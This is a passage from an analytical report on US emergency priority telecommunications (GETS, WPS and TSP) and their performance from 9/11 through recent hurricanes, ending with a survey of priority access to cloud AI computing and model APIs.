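On 11 September 2001, GETS users completed 89 percent of their calls while the telephone networks in New York and Washington were badly overloaded. In the following weeks, TSP put several hundred orders for new circuits ahead of other customers' orders. Neither scheme could replace the equipment lost in lower Manhattan, and officials had no priority on mobile networks.

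### Congestion and damage

Call volumes in New York, New Jersey and Washington rose to between 2 and 10 times normal. Mobile demand was up to 10 times normal in the affected areas and double across the country, according to estimates in the National Communications System's annual report (2002). Some people who couldn't make a mobile call could still send text messages. A network can hold a text until it has room, as eWeek's *Phone Nets On Call* explained. Sprint and WorldCom were two of the three long-distance companies that then handled GETS calls. In Nextgov's *Government calls get through* (2001), officials at both companies acknowledged the public's frustration but said it was critical that emergency workers have open lines.

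The worst damage was at 140 West Street, a Verizon switching centre beside the World Trade Center site. At about 5 p.m., 7 World Trade Center, a 46-storey building, collapsed into it. Water from broken mains and fire hoses then flooded the basement and shorted out cables that the debris had missed. GAO's *Potential Terrorist Attacks* (2003), a report on the financial markets, put the immediate losses at about 182,000 voice circuits and more than 1.6 million data circuits. Another 2.7 million data circuits passed through the building on their way elsewhere, so Verizon had to restore about 4.4 million data circuits in total.

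Other companies lost service too. Thirty of them had equipment at 140 West Street that linked their networks to Verizon's. Focal Communications' switch in lower Manhattan worked until about 11 p.m., when its backup power ran out. Technicians could not reach it in time.

*Exploring Solutions for Communications Reliability*, the National Communications System's annual report for fiscal 2001, stated that the collapse of the towers destroyed nearly a dozen mobile antenna sites. Verizon, however, told IT World Canada that as many as 10 of its base stations were down mainly because their landline connections ran through the World Trade Center. The company redirected base stations in New Jersey to cover lower Manhattan and arranged a temporary one across the river for that evening.

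Most of the damage at 140 West Street came late in the day, so congestion was probably the main obstacle for most callers during the first hours. By evening, many lines in lower Manhattan were dead, and GETS could not help anyone who depended on them.

### GETS results by day

GAO published the programme's figures for each of the first three days and for the whole event. Subtracting the first three days from the total gives the results for the later period:

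| Period | Calls attempted | Calls completed | Completion rate | GETS cards handed out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 11 September | 2,283 | 2,025 | 89% | 100 |
| 12 September | 628 | 556 | 89% | 100 |
| 13 September | 675 | 617 | 91% | 155 |
| Later days | 15,485 | 14,919 | 96% | 1,601 |
| Whole event | 19,071 | 18,117 | 95% | 1,956 |

The overall success rate of 95 percent overstates how well GETS worked at the start, because about four-fifths of the calls came after the first three days. About one call in nine failed on the first day, compared with one in 27 after the third day.

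Even so, 89 percent was a good result for the first day, just below the 90 percent target and well above the rate in Oklahoma City in 1995.

Official summaries have tended to use the more flattering averages. The Office of Management and Budget's *National Protection & Programs Division* states that the completion rate on 9/11 "exceeded 90%", which is true of the whole event but not of the first two days. The National Communications System reported that 95 percent of 4,000 calls to and from Manhattan got through in the first week, with similar success for another 3,000 calls in Arlington, Virginia, where the Pentagon is. But GETS users across the whole country attempted only 3,586 calls in the first three days, so at least 3,400 of those 7,000 calls must have come later in the week.

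GAO also gave two periods for the same total, 11 to 18 September in its text and 11 to 27 September in its table. The table is probably right, because the National Communications System also described a 17-day period, during which more than 1,500 people made GETS calls. Calls after 13 September would have averaged about 1,100 a day over the longer period but about 3,100 a day over the shorter one, well above the number on the day of the attacks.

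By a rough estimate, GETS added between 900 and 1,800 completed calls on the first day. Without priority, a network that could carry only its normal volume of calls would have completed about 1,140 of that day's 2,283 GETS calls at twice the normal demand, and about 230 at 10 times. The true gain could be lower, because networks have some spare capacity on a normal day and some GETS calls may have avoided the crowded areas.

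The National Communications System also reported that the attacks showed the value of letting GETS calls through when the PIN check breaks down. This implies that the check broke down for at least some callers.

### Who had a card

The programme handed out 1,956 GETS cards during the event, but only 100 of them on the first day. Enrolling people during the emergency therefore helped the recovery much more than it helped the initial response.

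The National Communications System issued emergency PINs to organisations with an obvious need for them, including the National Security Council, the FBI, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the National Military Command Center, and the director of the National Security Agency and his immediate staff. Many people there may already have had cards, but evidently not everyone who needed one did. The National Communications System counted just over 1,000 emergency PINs by the end of September. Its count excluded those that organisations had issued from their own stockpiles, which may explain why GAO's number is higher.

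The scheme already had many members, but most were federal. At the end of September 2001, federal bodies held 39,639 of the 52,654 PINs, or about three-quarters. Local governments held only 4,780 nationwide, although city police and fire departments are usually the first to respond to a disaster.

After the attacks, National Communications System staff reminded key officials to use their cards, contacting them by telephone, email and any other means that worked, according to Nextgov's *NCS holds emergency nets* (2001). Such reminders take time and are hardest to deliver when the telephone network is overloaded.

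Enrolment rose quickly after the attacks. The agency issued more than 4,000 PINs in the following month, and the total reached 68,533 a year later. Over that year, the number held by local governments rose by two-thirds, and the number held by private industry almost doubled. By January 2008 there were 178,357 active cards, according to NSTAC.

### The order to build mobile priority

In September 2001, an official with a GETS card and a mobile phone still had to compete with everyone else for a radio channel. The National Communications System acknowledged that this made emergency responders less likely to complete GETS calls from mobile phones.

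The agency had been working on mobile priority since 1995. In 1998 and 1999 it worked with an equipment manufacturer to demonstrate end-to-end priority for a mobile call. But the GETS programme had no funding for mobile priority, and the FCC's rules did not require companies to offer it.

In October 2001, the National Security Council gave the agency 60 days to relieve mobile congestion in Washington using technology already on the market, and a year to deploy a queueing system nationwide. The agency added New York to the Washington project.

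Both projects took longer than planned. For the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City in February 2002, the agency relied on satellite phones. T-Mobile's service in Washington and New York began in May, about seven months after the order. It had 2,253 users by mid-August.

Government and industry agreed on the initial technical requirements for the national service by February 2002. Manufacturers then wrote the software outside their usual development schedules. Even so, installation was not due to begin until December 2002, and the full service was planned for the end of 2003. In fiscal 2004, the National Communications System was still announcing wider coverage in the west and northeast of the country.

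In the six years before the attacks, the agency had neither a White House order nor the money, and this seems to have caused the earlier delay more than the technology did. T-Mobile's service used a priority feature that already existed in its type of network, and it was running within months of the White House order.

### New circuits under TSP

Between 11 and 30 September, 46 organisations made 552 requests for TSP priority on new circuits, according to the National Communications System. The Federal Reserve Board made 83 of them, the FBI 74 and the Port Authority of New York 53. In the same report, the agency also mentioned "more than 500" TSP orders and "in excess of 600" new assignments, possibly because it was counting requests at different stages or over slightly different periods.

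These numbers cover installation, not repair. Organisations that had lost an unregistered line could still request priority for a replacement. TSP also helped organisations that had moved to new offices get new lines sooner.

GAO found that telephone companies repaired government and health care services first, particularly circuits with TSP codes. They also provided new or rerouted lines for emergency workers. This suggests that the companies broadly followed the ranking, but it doesn't show how much time the ranking saved. A comparison with ordinary circuits probably doesn't exist, since in 2019 DHS was still asking for repair data from disasters.

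Many organisations seem to have realised after the attacks that they should have registered earlier. TSP requests tripled, and in fiscal 2002 the National Communications System issued 9,650 assignments for repair priority. Seventy-two organisations joined the scheme that year. The largest increases in requests came from the financial sector and state and local governments, and the Federal Reserve lent the agency an employee to help with the financial sector's requests.

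### Separate lines through one building

Many financial firms had paid for a second telephone line to keep them connected if the first failed. After the attacks, some found that both lines ran through 140 West Street and had failed together.

GAO reported that some firms had bought lines from different telephone companies and assumed that the lines took different routes. But a smaller company often rents the last stretch into a customer's building from the main local company, because building its own is expensive. Connecting a single building in New York typically cost about $150,000. Two companies could therefore sell a customer lines that shared the same cable or switching centre.

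More careful firms had mapped the routes of their lines when they bought them. Their telephone companies later moved some of the lines without telling the firms, so the maps were out of date by September 2001.

NSTAC had already reported in December 1997 that financial firms doubted telephone companies' assurances about separate routes. The firms had little means of checking, since only the telephone companies knew where the lines ran.

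Data systems had similar weak points. More than 30 banks lost their connection to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, because their data first passed through a Federal Reserve building in the affected area. The computers that ran Fedwire were outside lower Manhattan and kept working.

TSP could not have prevented these failures. A firm that had registered both of its lines would have had priority for repair, but it would still have had no service until one of them was repaired. A line on a truly separate route would have kept the firm connected.

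### Reopening the stock exchange

The New York Stock Exchange closed on the day of the attacks and reopened on Monday 17 September. Its building was undamaged. The main difficulty was that many firms that traded on it had lost their offices or their connections.

Telephone companies turned to the financial markets after dealing with government and health care. By Friday 14 September, firms able to trade accounted for only about 60 percent of the market's normal orders. Regulators and firms decided to wait until Monday to reopen the market, partly to test the repaired connections over the weekend and partly because they thought opening sooner would be unfair to customers of firms that were still cut off. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission also did not want to send 10,000 to 15,000 workers into the area during the rescue effort. Faster repairs alone might therefore not have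 brought the opening forward by much.

When the markets reopened, they handled record volumes without significant operational problems. The National Communications System wrote that TSP had played a "vital role" in bringing Wall Street back online. In its testimony on the markets' recovery, GAO instead emphasised the "heroic efforts" of market participants and infrastructure companies, and that the exchanges had largely escaped direct damage.

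### Priority, improvisation and mutual aid

GAO's explanation fits the repair work better. Debris blocked the normal cable routes at 140 West Street, so Verizon's staff ran new cables over the ground and up the outside of the building to the fifth and eighth floors. They also built a new cable vault on the first floor to replace the damaged one. Elsewhere, companies laid cables on the streets under temporary plastic covers.

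Verizon had about 100 people working in the building on 14 September and expected 300 to 500 over the weekend, according to eWeek's *Carriers Race to Reconnect Stock Exchange* (2001). It had more than 2,000 employees across lower Manhattan, according to Internet News' *Verizon Optimistic NYSE Lines Will Be Ready for Monday's Open*. Verizon's chief thanked AT&T and smaller competitors for helping to reroute traffic.

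The financial industry improvised as well. The company that processed trades for the New York Stock Exchange reconfigured working circuits that its customers had used for testing or settlement so that they could carry trades. Most banks that had lost access to Fedwire reconnected over dial-up lines, and some reported their transfers by telephone. Banks manually reported about $151 billion of transfers between 11 and 13 September, compared with the usual $200 million to $400 million a day.

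Telephone companies also had trouble reaching the damage. WorldCom's staff told GAO that they needed about two days to get clearance from the authorities, including the National Guard. The National Communications System's coordinating centre helped companies enter the restricted zone to make repairs and refuel generators, and held daily conference calls with them. This work was useful but was not part of any priority scheme. The National Communications System's own review later found that it needed better plans, communications, security clearances and coordination with industry.

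The telephone companies and their customers deserve most of the credit for restoring service. TSP added several hundred urgent orders to a job that involved 4.4 million data circuits, and a priority ranking could not provide cable, electricity or passes through a checkpoint. Comparing those numbers somewhat understates TSP's value, because a line for the FBI or the Federal Reserve mattered more than a typical circuit, and TSP gave companies an agreed reason to install it first.

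GETS made a clearer difference, because its users completed most of their calls on a day when other callers often could not get through. But it carried only voice calls, and the markets could not reopen until their data circuits were also restored.

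## Performance in hurricanes and other emergencies since 2003

By August 2003, officials could get priority on some mobile calls as well as on landline calls. GAO published results for seven events between that month and January 2009. GETS users completed about 92 percent or more of their calls in each event. WPS completion rates ranged from 65 to 99 percent, with the lowest during a presidential inauguration, when nothing was damaged. The programme has released much less since, and the latest public results for a named event appear to be from 2018.

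### Seven events from 2003 to 2009

The National Communications System supplied these figures to GAO:

| Event | GETS calls attempted | GETS calls completed | GETS rate | WPS calls attempted | WPS calls completed | WPS rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Northeastern blackout, 2003 | 1,087 | 997 | 92% | 116 | 95 | 82% |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 28,556 | 27,058 | 95% | 3,784 | 3,356 | 89% |
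| Hurricane Rita, 2005 | 14,139 | 13,475 | 95% | 2,308 | 2,028 | 88% |
| San Diego fires, 2007 | 5,152 | 5,147 | 100% | 2,617 | 2,582 | 99% |
| Hurricane Gustav, 2008 | 7,026 | 6,923 | 99% | 3,311 | 3,028 | 91% |
| Hurricane Ike, 2008 | 17,525 | 17,301 | 99% | 7,231 | 6,884 | 95% |
| Presidential inauguration, 2009 | 4,032 | 4,005 | 99% | 1,615 | 1,050 | 65% |

Taken together, users completed 97 percent of their GETS calls and 91 percent of their WPS calls.

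The blackout of 14 August 2003 was the first emergency in which officials had WPS, which then worked only on T-Mobile's network. In Route Fifty's *Blackout is first test for emergency wireless telecom* (2003), a programme official named Graves said the service worked wherever T-Mobile's base stations had power, including in New York, Cleveland and Detroit. Users completed 13 of 22 WPS calls on the first day and 55 of 56 on the third. The numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion, but the improvement is consistent with power returning to the network and congestion easing.

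The San Diego result is less impressive than it looks. GAO's table starts the count on 24 October (and misprints the year as 2005), three days after the largest fires broke out. By then, hundreds of thousands of people had left their homes. If the day and month are right, the near-perfect rates leave out the period when the networks were probably busiest.

### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina crossed southern Florida before it reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005. In Florida it damaged some telephone equipment and left the rest congested. A senior state emergency official told GAO that GETS got calls through when ordinary dialling had failed.

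The damage on the Gulf Coast was far worse. More than 3 million telephone customers lost service. Floods disabled many of the buildings that housed the telephone companies' switches, and damage shut down about 1,500 mobile sites. The National Communications System ranked the damage to communications among the worst of any disaster in the country's history.

GETS users completed 27,058 of 28,556 calls, and WPS users completed 3,356 of 3,784. The National Communications System attributed most of the failures to damage.

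GAO's table does not make clear that its GETS and WPS totals cover different periods. The GETS total covers 12 days, but the WPS total covers only three, because it exactly equals the sum of the figures for 29, 30 and 31 August. Over those three days, users attempted 5,491 GETS calls and 3,784 WPS calls. Mobile calls were therefore about two-fifths of all priority calls at the start of the disaster, a much larger share than the totals suggest. Data on WPS performance after 31 August are not public.

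After the attacks of September 2001, the GETS completion rate started at 89 percent and rose as the crowding eased. During Katrina, it was 96 percent on the first day and a little under 95 percent after the third day. This fits the programme's explanation, since congestion usually eases within days, while a flooded switch stays out of service until somebody can reach it.

Users also attempted only 1,075 GETS calls on the day of landfall, compared with 2,345 two days later and about 2,560 the day after that. Some officials may have had less need to call while the storm was still passing. Others may have had no working telephone, and the completion rate excludes them.

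### Repair crews at the checkpoints

TSP required telephone companies to repair priority circuits first, but after Katrina some crews could not reach the damage. An independent panel that reviewed the disaster for the FCC found that before the storm nobody had set up a way to issue passes to repair workers.

Louisiana and other authorities began issuing credentials afterwards. Workers told the panel that a pass accepted at one checkpoint might be refused at the next, and that some checkpoints required different documents. Crews ended up carrying several credentials along with letters from federal, state and local officials. They didn't know which agency had the authority to let them in, and curfews also delayed them.

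Industry representatives told GAO that repair crews had struggled to enter disaster areas since Hurricane Hugo in 1989, and crews had the same trouble in Manhattan in 2001.

The National Communications System could not solve the access problem alone, because it did not control the checkpoints. Its 2006 report described work with state and local governments and companies on a standard access procedure. The agency was also studying whether the government could give the companies priority for fuel, security, temporary housing and equipment parking. This was a sensible extension of TSP, because crews need fuel and housing to make even the highest-priority repairs.

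By 2009 the agency had worked on access procedures with Georgia and Louisiana and had begun to catalogue the rules elsewhere. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published draft national guidelines for credentials in November 2008, more than three years after Katrina.

### Failures before a storm arrives

Hurricane Rita reached land on 24 September 2005, less than four weeks after Katrina. The National Communications System blamed damage for most of the failed calls in this storm as well, but the daily figures suggest that congestion was important before landfall:

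| Hurricane Rita | GETS calls attempted | Share that failed | WPS calls attempted | Share that failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 22–23 September, before landfall | 2,994 | 8.7% | 1,199 | 12.8% |
| 24–29 September | 11,145 | 3.6% | 1,109 | 11.4% |

GETS calls were more than twice as likely to fail in the two days before Rita made landfall as in the six days that began with landfall. More than half of all failed WPS calls also came in those two days. Rita could not yet have damaged the Texas network, but people were evacuating the coast in huge numbers, and many of them would have been on the phone. Some of the early failures may have been calls to places Katrina had already wrecked.

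The agency's explanation may still be correct for the later period. It appears in the text of GAO's report, which gives totals only from 24 September onwards, while the report's table starts on 22 September.

Mobile calls followed a similar pattern during Hurricane Ike. WPS users completed 91 percent of their calls on 11 September 2008, two days before landfall in Texas, and 97 percent on the day of landfall. Over the same period, the completion rate for GETS calls fell from nearly 100 percent to 97 percent.

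Gustav's totals are harder to interpret. GAO dates them to 1–3 September 2008, but the daily figures for those dates add up to fewer than half of the calls. WPS users completed 96 percent of the calls listed by day and 86 percent of the rest. The rest may have been made during the evacuation of New Orleans before the storm, or in the days after it.

### The 2009 inauguration

About 2 million people came to Washington for Barack Obama's inauguration on 20 January 2009. The National Communications System had warned subscribers to expect delays on mobile phones and reminded them to use their priority services. Mobile companies brought in extra equipment to add capacity, but officials still reported extreme congestion and many blocked calls.

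Users attempted 771 GETS calls that day and completed about 99 percent of them. They attempted 658 WPS calls and completed 60 percent. From 16 to 20 January, they completed 65 percent of WPS calls.

The radio link is the most likely reason for the gap. A GETS call from a desk phone did not need a radio channel at the caller's end, and the landline network evidently had spare capacity. A WPS caller in the crowd had about half a minute to get a channel from a base station that thousands of others were trying to use.

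However, one busy mobile site can serve several hundred priority callers an hour, so the officials' 658 calls in 24 hours should not have filled the priority queues by themselves unless they came in a short burst from a few places. Many of the failures may have happened at the receiving end. An official calling a colleague elsewhere in the crowd needed two radio channels, one for each phone. If each end had an independent 77 percent chance of getting a channel, only about 60 percent of such calls would succeed.

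The 60 percent completion rate is good evidence that WPS performed badly on inauguration day, but somewhat weaker evidence of how much of the trouble came from crowded channels. Users completed only 69 percent of their WPS calls on 16 January, four days before the ceremony, and 67 percent on the 17th. Washington was busy on both days, but the inauguration crowd had not yet arrived. The programme activated about 3,700 new WPS accounts between 16 and 20 January, so some of the failures may have come from new users testing their phones or dialling incorrectly. GAO did not publish a breakdown of the causes.

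WPS appears to have worked better during Katrina, which damaged about 1,500 mobile sites, than at an inauguration where every site was intact. This is partly because phone companies don't count every failed call. A phone near a crowded base station can often reach the network but then fail to get a channel, which the company records as a failure. If the base station is dead, the phone may not reach any network, and the company then has no record of the attempt.

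### Storms, a bombing and a stadium after 2009

*Priority Telecommunications Services for First Responders* (Chassin and Runfola, 2015), an article by two Department of Homeland Security officials, reports that users completed more than 99 percent of GETS calls during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, while a quarter of commercial mobile sites had lost power. The high completion rate is consistent with those power cuts because GETS mainly serves landlines. The article gives no WPS completion rate for Sandy, which would have been more informative about the effect of the power cuts. The programme also processed more than 200 TSP requests for new circuits.

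After two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon in April 2013, users completed 92 percent of their WPS calls, and the programme expedited 152 enrolment requests. Matthew Metzger, who ran Boston College's student ambulance service, was in a group of 30 people, nearly all emergency responders. He said nobody could get an ordinary call out, but his call connected as soon as he dialled *272. No one else in the group had heard of GETS or WPS until that afternoon.

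Some of the emergencies were much smaller. At a Boise State University football game in 2014, a team detected radioactive material in the stadium. The team used WPS to stay in touch with security staff during the search, and found a spectator who had recently had a medical test with a radioactive tracer.

For Hurricane Matthew in 2016, a CISA fact sheet reports that GETS completed 100 percent of more than 2,300 calls. It gives no figure for WPS.

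After Hurricane Harvey struck Houston in 2017, 98 percent of mobile towers were working again within a week, according to an FCC staff report quoted in NPSTC's *FCC Staff Hurricane Report Details Actions to Bolter Response*. (NPSTC is a federation of public safety organisations.) Later that year, Hurricanes Irma and Maria largely destroyed the communications networks of Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Completion rates for the three storms do not appear to be public. Comparing them would have been useful, because priority calling should have helped more in Houston than on the islands.

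Hurricane Michael did catastrophic damage to mobile service in the Florida Panhandle in October 2018. CISA's *DHS Priority Telecommunications Services Help Calls Go Through During Hurricane Season* (2019) nevertheless reports completion rates of 98.51 percent for about 874 GETS calls and 99.54 percent for about 438 WPS calls. That means 13 GETS calls and two WPS calls failed. Officials in the Panhandle probably tried and failed to make many more than two priority calls from their mobile phones, but the WPS rate seems to leave out attempts made without a signal.

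The same article reports 317 urgent WPS activations, 50 urgent GETS cards and 41 TSP assignments for new circuits. The response to Michael therefore required adding far more mobile users than landline users, whereas during Katrina the programme had mostly issued GETS cards.

### Helene, Milton and the emergencies of 2025 and 2026

Hurricane Helene came ashore in Florida on 26 September 2024 and caused flooding as far north as Virginia. The FCC reminded subscribers beforehand that they could use their priority services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Restoration of Cell Phone Services* (2024), mobile companies afterwards faced mostly physical obstacles. Blocked or broken roads kept crews away from mobile sites, many sites had no power, and the storm had cut the fibre lines connecting them to the rest of the network.

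By 2 October, nearly a week after landfall, AT&T and Verizon had restored 60 percent of their affected sites, according to a media report. In North Carolina, FEMA placed Starlink satellite equipment in every county's emergency operations centre. This gave officials a working connection, which GETS and WPS could not provide where the network was down.

The FCC had also changed its rules since the earlier storms. In a disaster it could now require mobile companies to let each other's customers use whichever network was still working, where feasible, and to help one another under agreements made beforehand. For an official whose own company's tower is down, that may be more useful than priority on the network. Companies also had to report their outages daily, which had been voluntary in 2022. This removes one of their objections to reporting TSP repair times, which was that a new duty might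 drive companies out of a voluntary system.

Hurricane Milton hit Florida two weeks after Helene. The FCC's *Consumer Communications Tips* lists another reminder about priority services and a series of network outage reports. No completion rates for either storm seem to have been published.

The FCC sent subscribers a reminder for Winter Storm Fern in January 2026 and issued a second notice with the same advice later that year. The FCC (2026) tells users to make practice calls, to test WPS whenever they change phones, and not to use GETS or WPS to dial 911. It also warns that the line may go silent after they enter the number they are calling. A user who did not know this might hang up before the call connected.

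### A fire department's data in 2018

In the summer of 2018, Verizon slowed the mobile data of the Santa Clara County fire department, which was helping to fight the Mendocino Complex Fire in northern California, then the largest recorded in the state. The department had sent a command vehicle that used a Verizon connection to track crews and equipment. After the department used up the full-speed data in its monthly plan, Verizon cut the connection to about one two-hundredth of its former speed.

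Anthony Bowden, the county's fire chief, said in a sworn declaration for a lawsuit over the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules that Verizon confirmed it was limiting the connection but would not lift the limit until the department moved to a plan costing more than twice as much. In the meantime, he said, firefighters used other agencies' connections and their own phones. Verizon said that its practice was to lift such limits for emergency responders who asked, and that its customer service staff had made a mistake.

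This failure resulted from the department's contract with Verizon, which did not include full-speed data for the whole month, rather than from damage or a lack of network capacity. GETS and WPS would not have helped, because they give priority to voice calls and the command vehicle needed data.

Verizon's practice of lifting the limits was less reliable than a contract term because it depended on a sales or support employee knowing about it and applying it during the fire. Verizon soon announced that it had removed the limits for emergency responders on the West Coast and in Hawaii and would offer them a new plan without such limits.

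### What the completion rate misses

GETS users completed almost every call during the San Diego fires, but this doesn't show how much difference priority made, because the programme doesn't publish the completion rate for ordinary calls at the same place and time. Priority added almost nothing if ordinary callers also completed 99 percent of their calls, as they do on a normal day, but it helped a great deal if they completed only 20 percent.

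Individual accounts show that priority calls sometimes work when ordinary calls do not. Metzger's group in Boston tried both kinds of call from the same spot within minutes. During an ice storm in March 2014, Richard Bartlett of the Kentucky Hospital Association was trying to reach a hospital whose power and backup generator had both failed. He kept hearing that all circuits were busy, then used his GETS card and got through. These accounts can't show how often priority calls succeed in such conditions, because Chassin and Runfola were promoting the services and had no reason to include users whose priority calls had failed.

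Records of failed calls also leave out callers who never reach the network. In 2009 mobile companies could record a failed WPS call only if it reached their switching centre. They could not count calls that reached a base station but went no further, or attempts from phones with no signal. CISA's *Priority Telecommunications Services (PTS)* (2024), a set of training slides, tells users to check for a signal before calling and to turn off Wi-Fi because it can interfere with WPS.

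During Hurricane Michael, users completed 436 of 438 recorded WPS calls. An unknown number of attempts may have gone unrecorded by any switching centre, and these could change the completion rate a great deal. The true rate was 81 percent if another 100 attempts failed unrecorded, and 52 percent if 400 did.

The definition of success is also generous, because it includes calls that reach a busy line or go unanswered. The rate is therefore a poor measure of whether, for example, a governor reached a hospital director, especially in an emergency, when people in demand are often already on the phone. It also doesn't show how many calls connected and then dropped.

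The measure can understate the service's performance because it counts attempts rather than people. An official who gets through on the third try adds two failures and one success. At the inauguration's 60 percent rate, three independent attempts would give an official about a 94 percent chance of getting through at least once. But attempts made minutes apart from the same crowded spot are not really independent, and each failed attempt could take half a minute.

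Averages for a whole event can hide a bad start. During the blackout, the WPS rate was 82 percent overall but 59 percent on the first day. In Katrina, by contrast, WPS did best on the first day, at 93 percent, and then fell to 87 percent. Daily figures are therefore useful, and hourly ones would be even more useful for a bombing or an earthquake, where much of the congestion may be over by evening.

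The programme could fix some of these problems fairly cheaply. Mobile companies already know how many ordinary calls fail at their switching centres, so CISA could ask them for that number as well as the WPS figure. An app on the user's phone could, in principle, record every call attempt, including those made without a signal, and send the record later.

### GAO's criticisms and the rates CISA now claims

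GAO concluded in 2009 that the programme risked overstating the performance of WPS and misleading decision makers, mainly because its measure left out failed calls that mobile companies could not detect. The programme's officials agreed that they could improve the measure and said they were working with the companies on a way to track every WPS call. They did not commit to changing the measure in the meantime.

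The measure also combined GETS, WPS and a classified calling service into one rate. The target was 90 percent, and the programme reported 94 percent for fiscal 2007 and 97 percent for fiscal 2008. A combined rate can hide a serious failure in one service. For the 2009 inauguration, the combined rate for GETS and WPS was 89.5 percent, just below the target, even though more than a third of WPS calls failed.

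GAO also criticised how the programme measured its performance. Some enrolment targets were lower than the numbers it had already reached. For example, it aimed for 204,000 GETS subscribers in fiscal 2009 after finishing the previous year with 208,600. It had no measure of how well it coordinated repairs after a disaster, one of its main jobs. The Department of Homeland Security accepted GAO's recommendation to strengthen the measures, but its written reply promised only to "continue to develop performance measures at all levels".

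Twelve years later, the department's inspector general found a more basic weakness. CISA had no adequate process for checking the performance data that the companies supply, so it could have been reporting inaccurate results. The audit followed a hotline complaint about a lost connection and largely untested services, according to HSToday's *OIG*. The auditors found that the lost connection was an isolated fault, which the company had fixed, and that CISA tested its services periodically. DHS OIG's *CISA Should Validate Priority Telecommunications Services Performance Data* recommends a quality check on the companies' figures before CISA reports them. The federal website that tracks such audits lists the recommendation as open.

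In a separate report, GAO criticised CISA for not assessing whether its wider support for the communications industry was effective. In August 2026, CISA gave GAO evidence that it surveys its partners about the value and timeliness of its work, and GAO closed the recommendation. Such surveys may help CISA improve its services, but they can't replace records of which calls failed.

The call completion rates that CISA claims publicly have risen over time. A brochure from CISA (2014) gives GETS a rate of more than 95 percent in several disasters, including the attacks of 2001 and Katrina, although GAO's figures for both are just under 95 percent. DHS's *WPS Fact Sheet* (2019) gave WPS a historical rate of more than 93 percent. CISA's web pages now claim 98 percent for GETS and 95 percent for WPS, but one page, *Resilient Together with Priority Telecommunications Services (PTS)*, claims only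 "greater than 90%" for the two services, used separately or together.

The pages don't list the emergencies or years that the current rates cover. The GETS rate is about one percentage point higher than the combined result for the seven events in GAO's table, and the WPS rate is about four points higher. Some of the improvement could be real, because mobile companies have since introduced priority signalling and more of the network can now recognise a priority call. The difference could also come from a different choice of events, or from failures that the companies still do not record.

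WPS has also grown since its last published test. It had about 155,000 users in April 2019, six months after Hurricane Michael, and more than 606,000 by 2022. About four times as many people may now join the same queues in a disaster, and no public result shows how well the service performs with that many users.

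## Existing and proposed priority access to cloud AI computing

Cloud companies, which rent out computers in their data centres, already give some customers priority based on what they have bought rather than their role in an emergency. Since 2021, federal officials, companies and analysts have suggested several ways to secure computing for a crisis, mainly for the military, but most of these are still proposals.

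### Reserved, on-demand and interruptible machines

An on-demand customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, pays for a machine while using it and has no advance reservation. If AWS has no machine free in the requested location, the customer gets an error message. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InsufficientInstanceCapacity errors* advises waiting a few minutes and trying again, or asking for fewer machines.

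A customer who can't accept that risk can pay to reserve machines in advance. According to AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations*, a customer can reserve machines of a particular type in a particular location for as long as it likes, but pays for them even when they are idle.

AWS customers have to reserve capacity before a shortage, because they can't do so once capacity errors have begun, according to a reply on AWS's help forum to the question *When is it better to purchase an on demand capacity reservation*. This is only a forum answer, but it makes sense, since AWS can set aside only the machines it has free. AWS also caps the number of machines each account can run or reserve, so an organisation planning for a large emergency might need to get its cap raised beforehand.

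Most AI work runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. AWS lets customers reserve its main GPU machines for fixed dates, on terms set out in *Capacity Blocks for ML*. Customers can book a block of time up to eight weeks ahead, and it can start within 30 minutes if one is available. An organisation can hold up to 256 machines on any one date, or 2,048 GPUs if each machine has eight. AWS starts shutting the machines down at 11:00 UTC on the last day, so a defender who still needed them during an emergency would have to extend the block before then.

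The cheapest AWS machines are spare ones, which customers rent at a steep discount and must give back when AWS needs them, as AWS's *Spot Instance interruptions* explains. Customers get two minutes' notice, according to Horsfield's *Best practices for handling EC2 Spot Instance interruptions*. This is preemption, as on a telephone network, except that the customer has agreed to it in exchange for a lower price.

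Since November 2025, AWS customers have been able to lend idle reserved machines to other teams in their organisation and reclaim them at any time, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 announces interruptible Capacity Reservations* (2025). The borrowing team gets a two-minute warning before AWS shuts down its work. A hospital group could therefore reserve machines for emergencies and use them for research in the meantime. It would still pay for all of them, and it could not take machines from other customers.

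### Priority for requests to AI models

Many defenders would send requests to a model that an AI company runs for its customers, rather than rent machines. AI companies measure this use in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and limit how many tokens each customer can send or receive per minute.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes the company's limits as maximum allowed usage, "not guaranteed minimums". The company's standard service is "best-effort", so a customer well below the limit can still get an error when the servers are overloaded.

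Anthropic used to sell priority access to its models through its Priority Tier. Customers committed to a number of tokens per minute for one to 12 months, and their requests went ahead of everyone else's. The target was 99.5 percent uptime, which allows about three and a half hours of downtime a month. Requests above the committed amount got standard service. *Service tiers*, Anthropic's current documentation, states that the company no longer sells these commitments. Existing commitments don't cover many of its newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

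Since July 2026, OpenAI has marketed its priority processing as a faster service called *Fast mode*. It gives responses up to 2.5 times faster for a higher price per token, which is double the standard rate on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Fast and standard requests count towards the same limit, so paying more doesn't let a customer send more requests.

If a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may process some of its requests at standard speed and charge the standard rate for them. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that customers sending a million input tokens a minute should increase their traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take about an hour and a half. The limit could matter a great deal in an emergency, because a company that had just discovered an attack would probably want to increase its traffic faster.

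Some enterprise customers may get credits if OpenAI misses its speed targets on GPT-5.6 and earlier models, but OpenAI makes no such commitment for GPT-6 Astra. Credits would lower a defender's bill after an attack but would not speed up service during it.

The French AI company Mistral offers a *Priority Tier* that puts eligible requests ahead of standard ones under heavy load, but only within limits set for each customer and only if the company has priority capacity available for that model and region. OpenAI offers a lower-priority option, *Flex processing*, which costs less but responds more slowly and is occasionally unavailable.

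### Microsoft's priorities in March 2020

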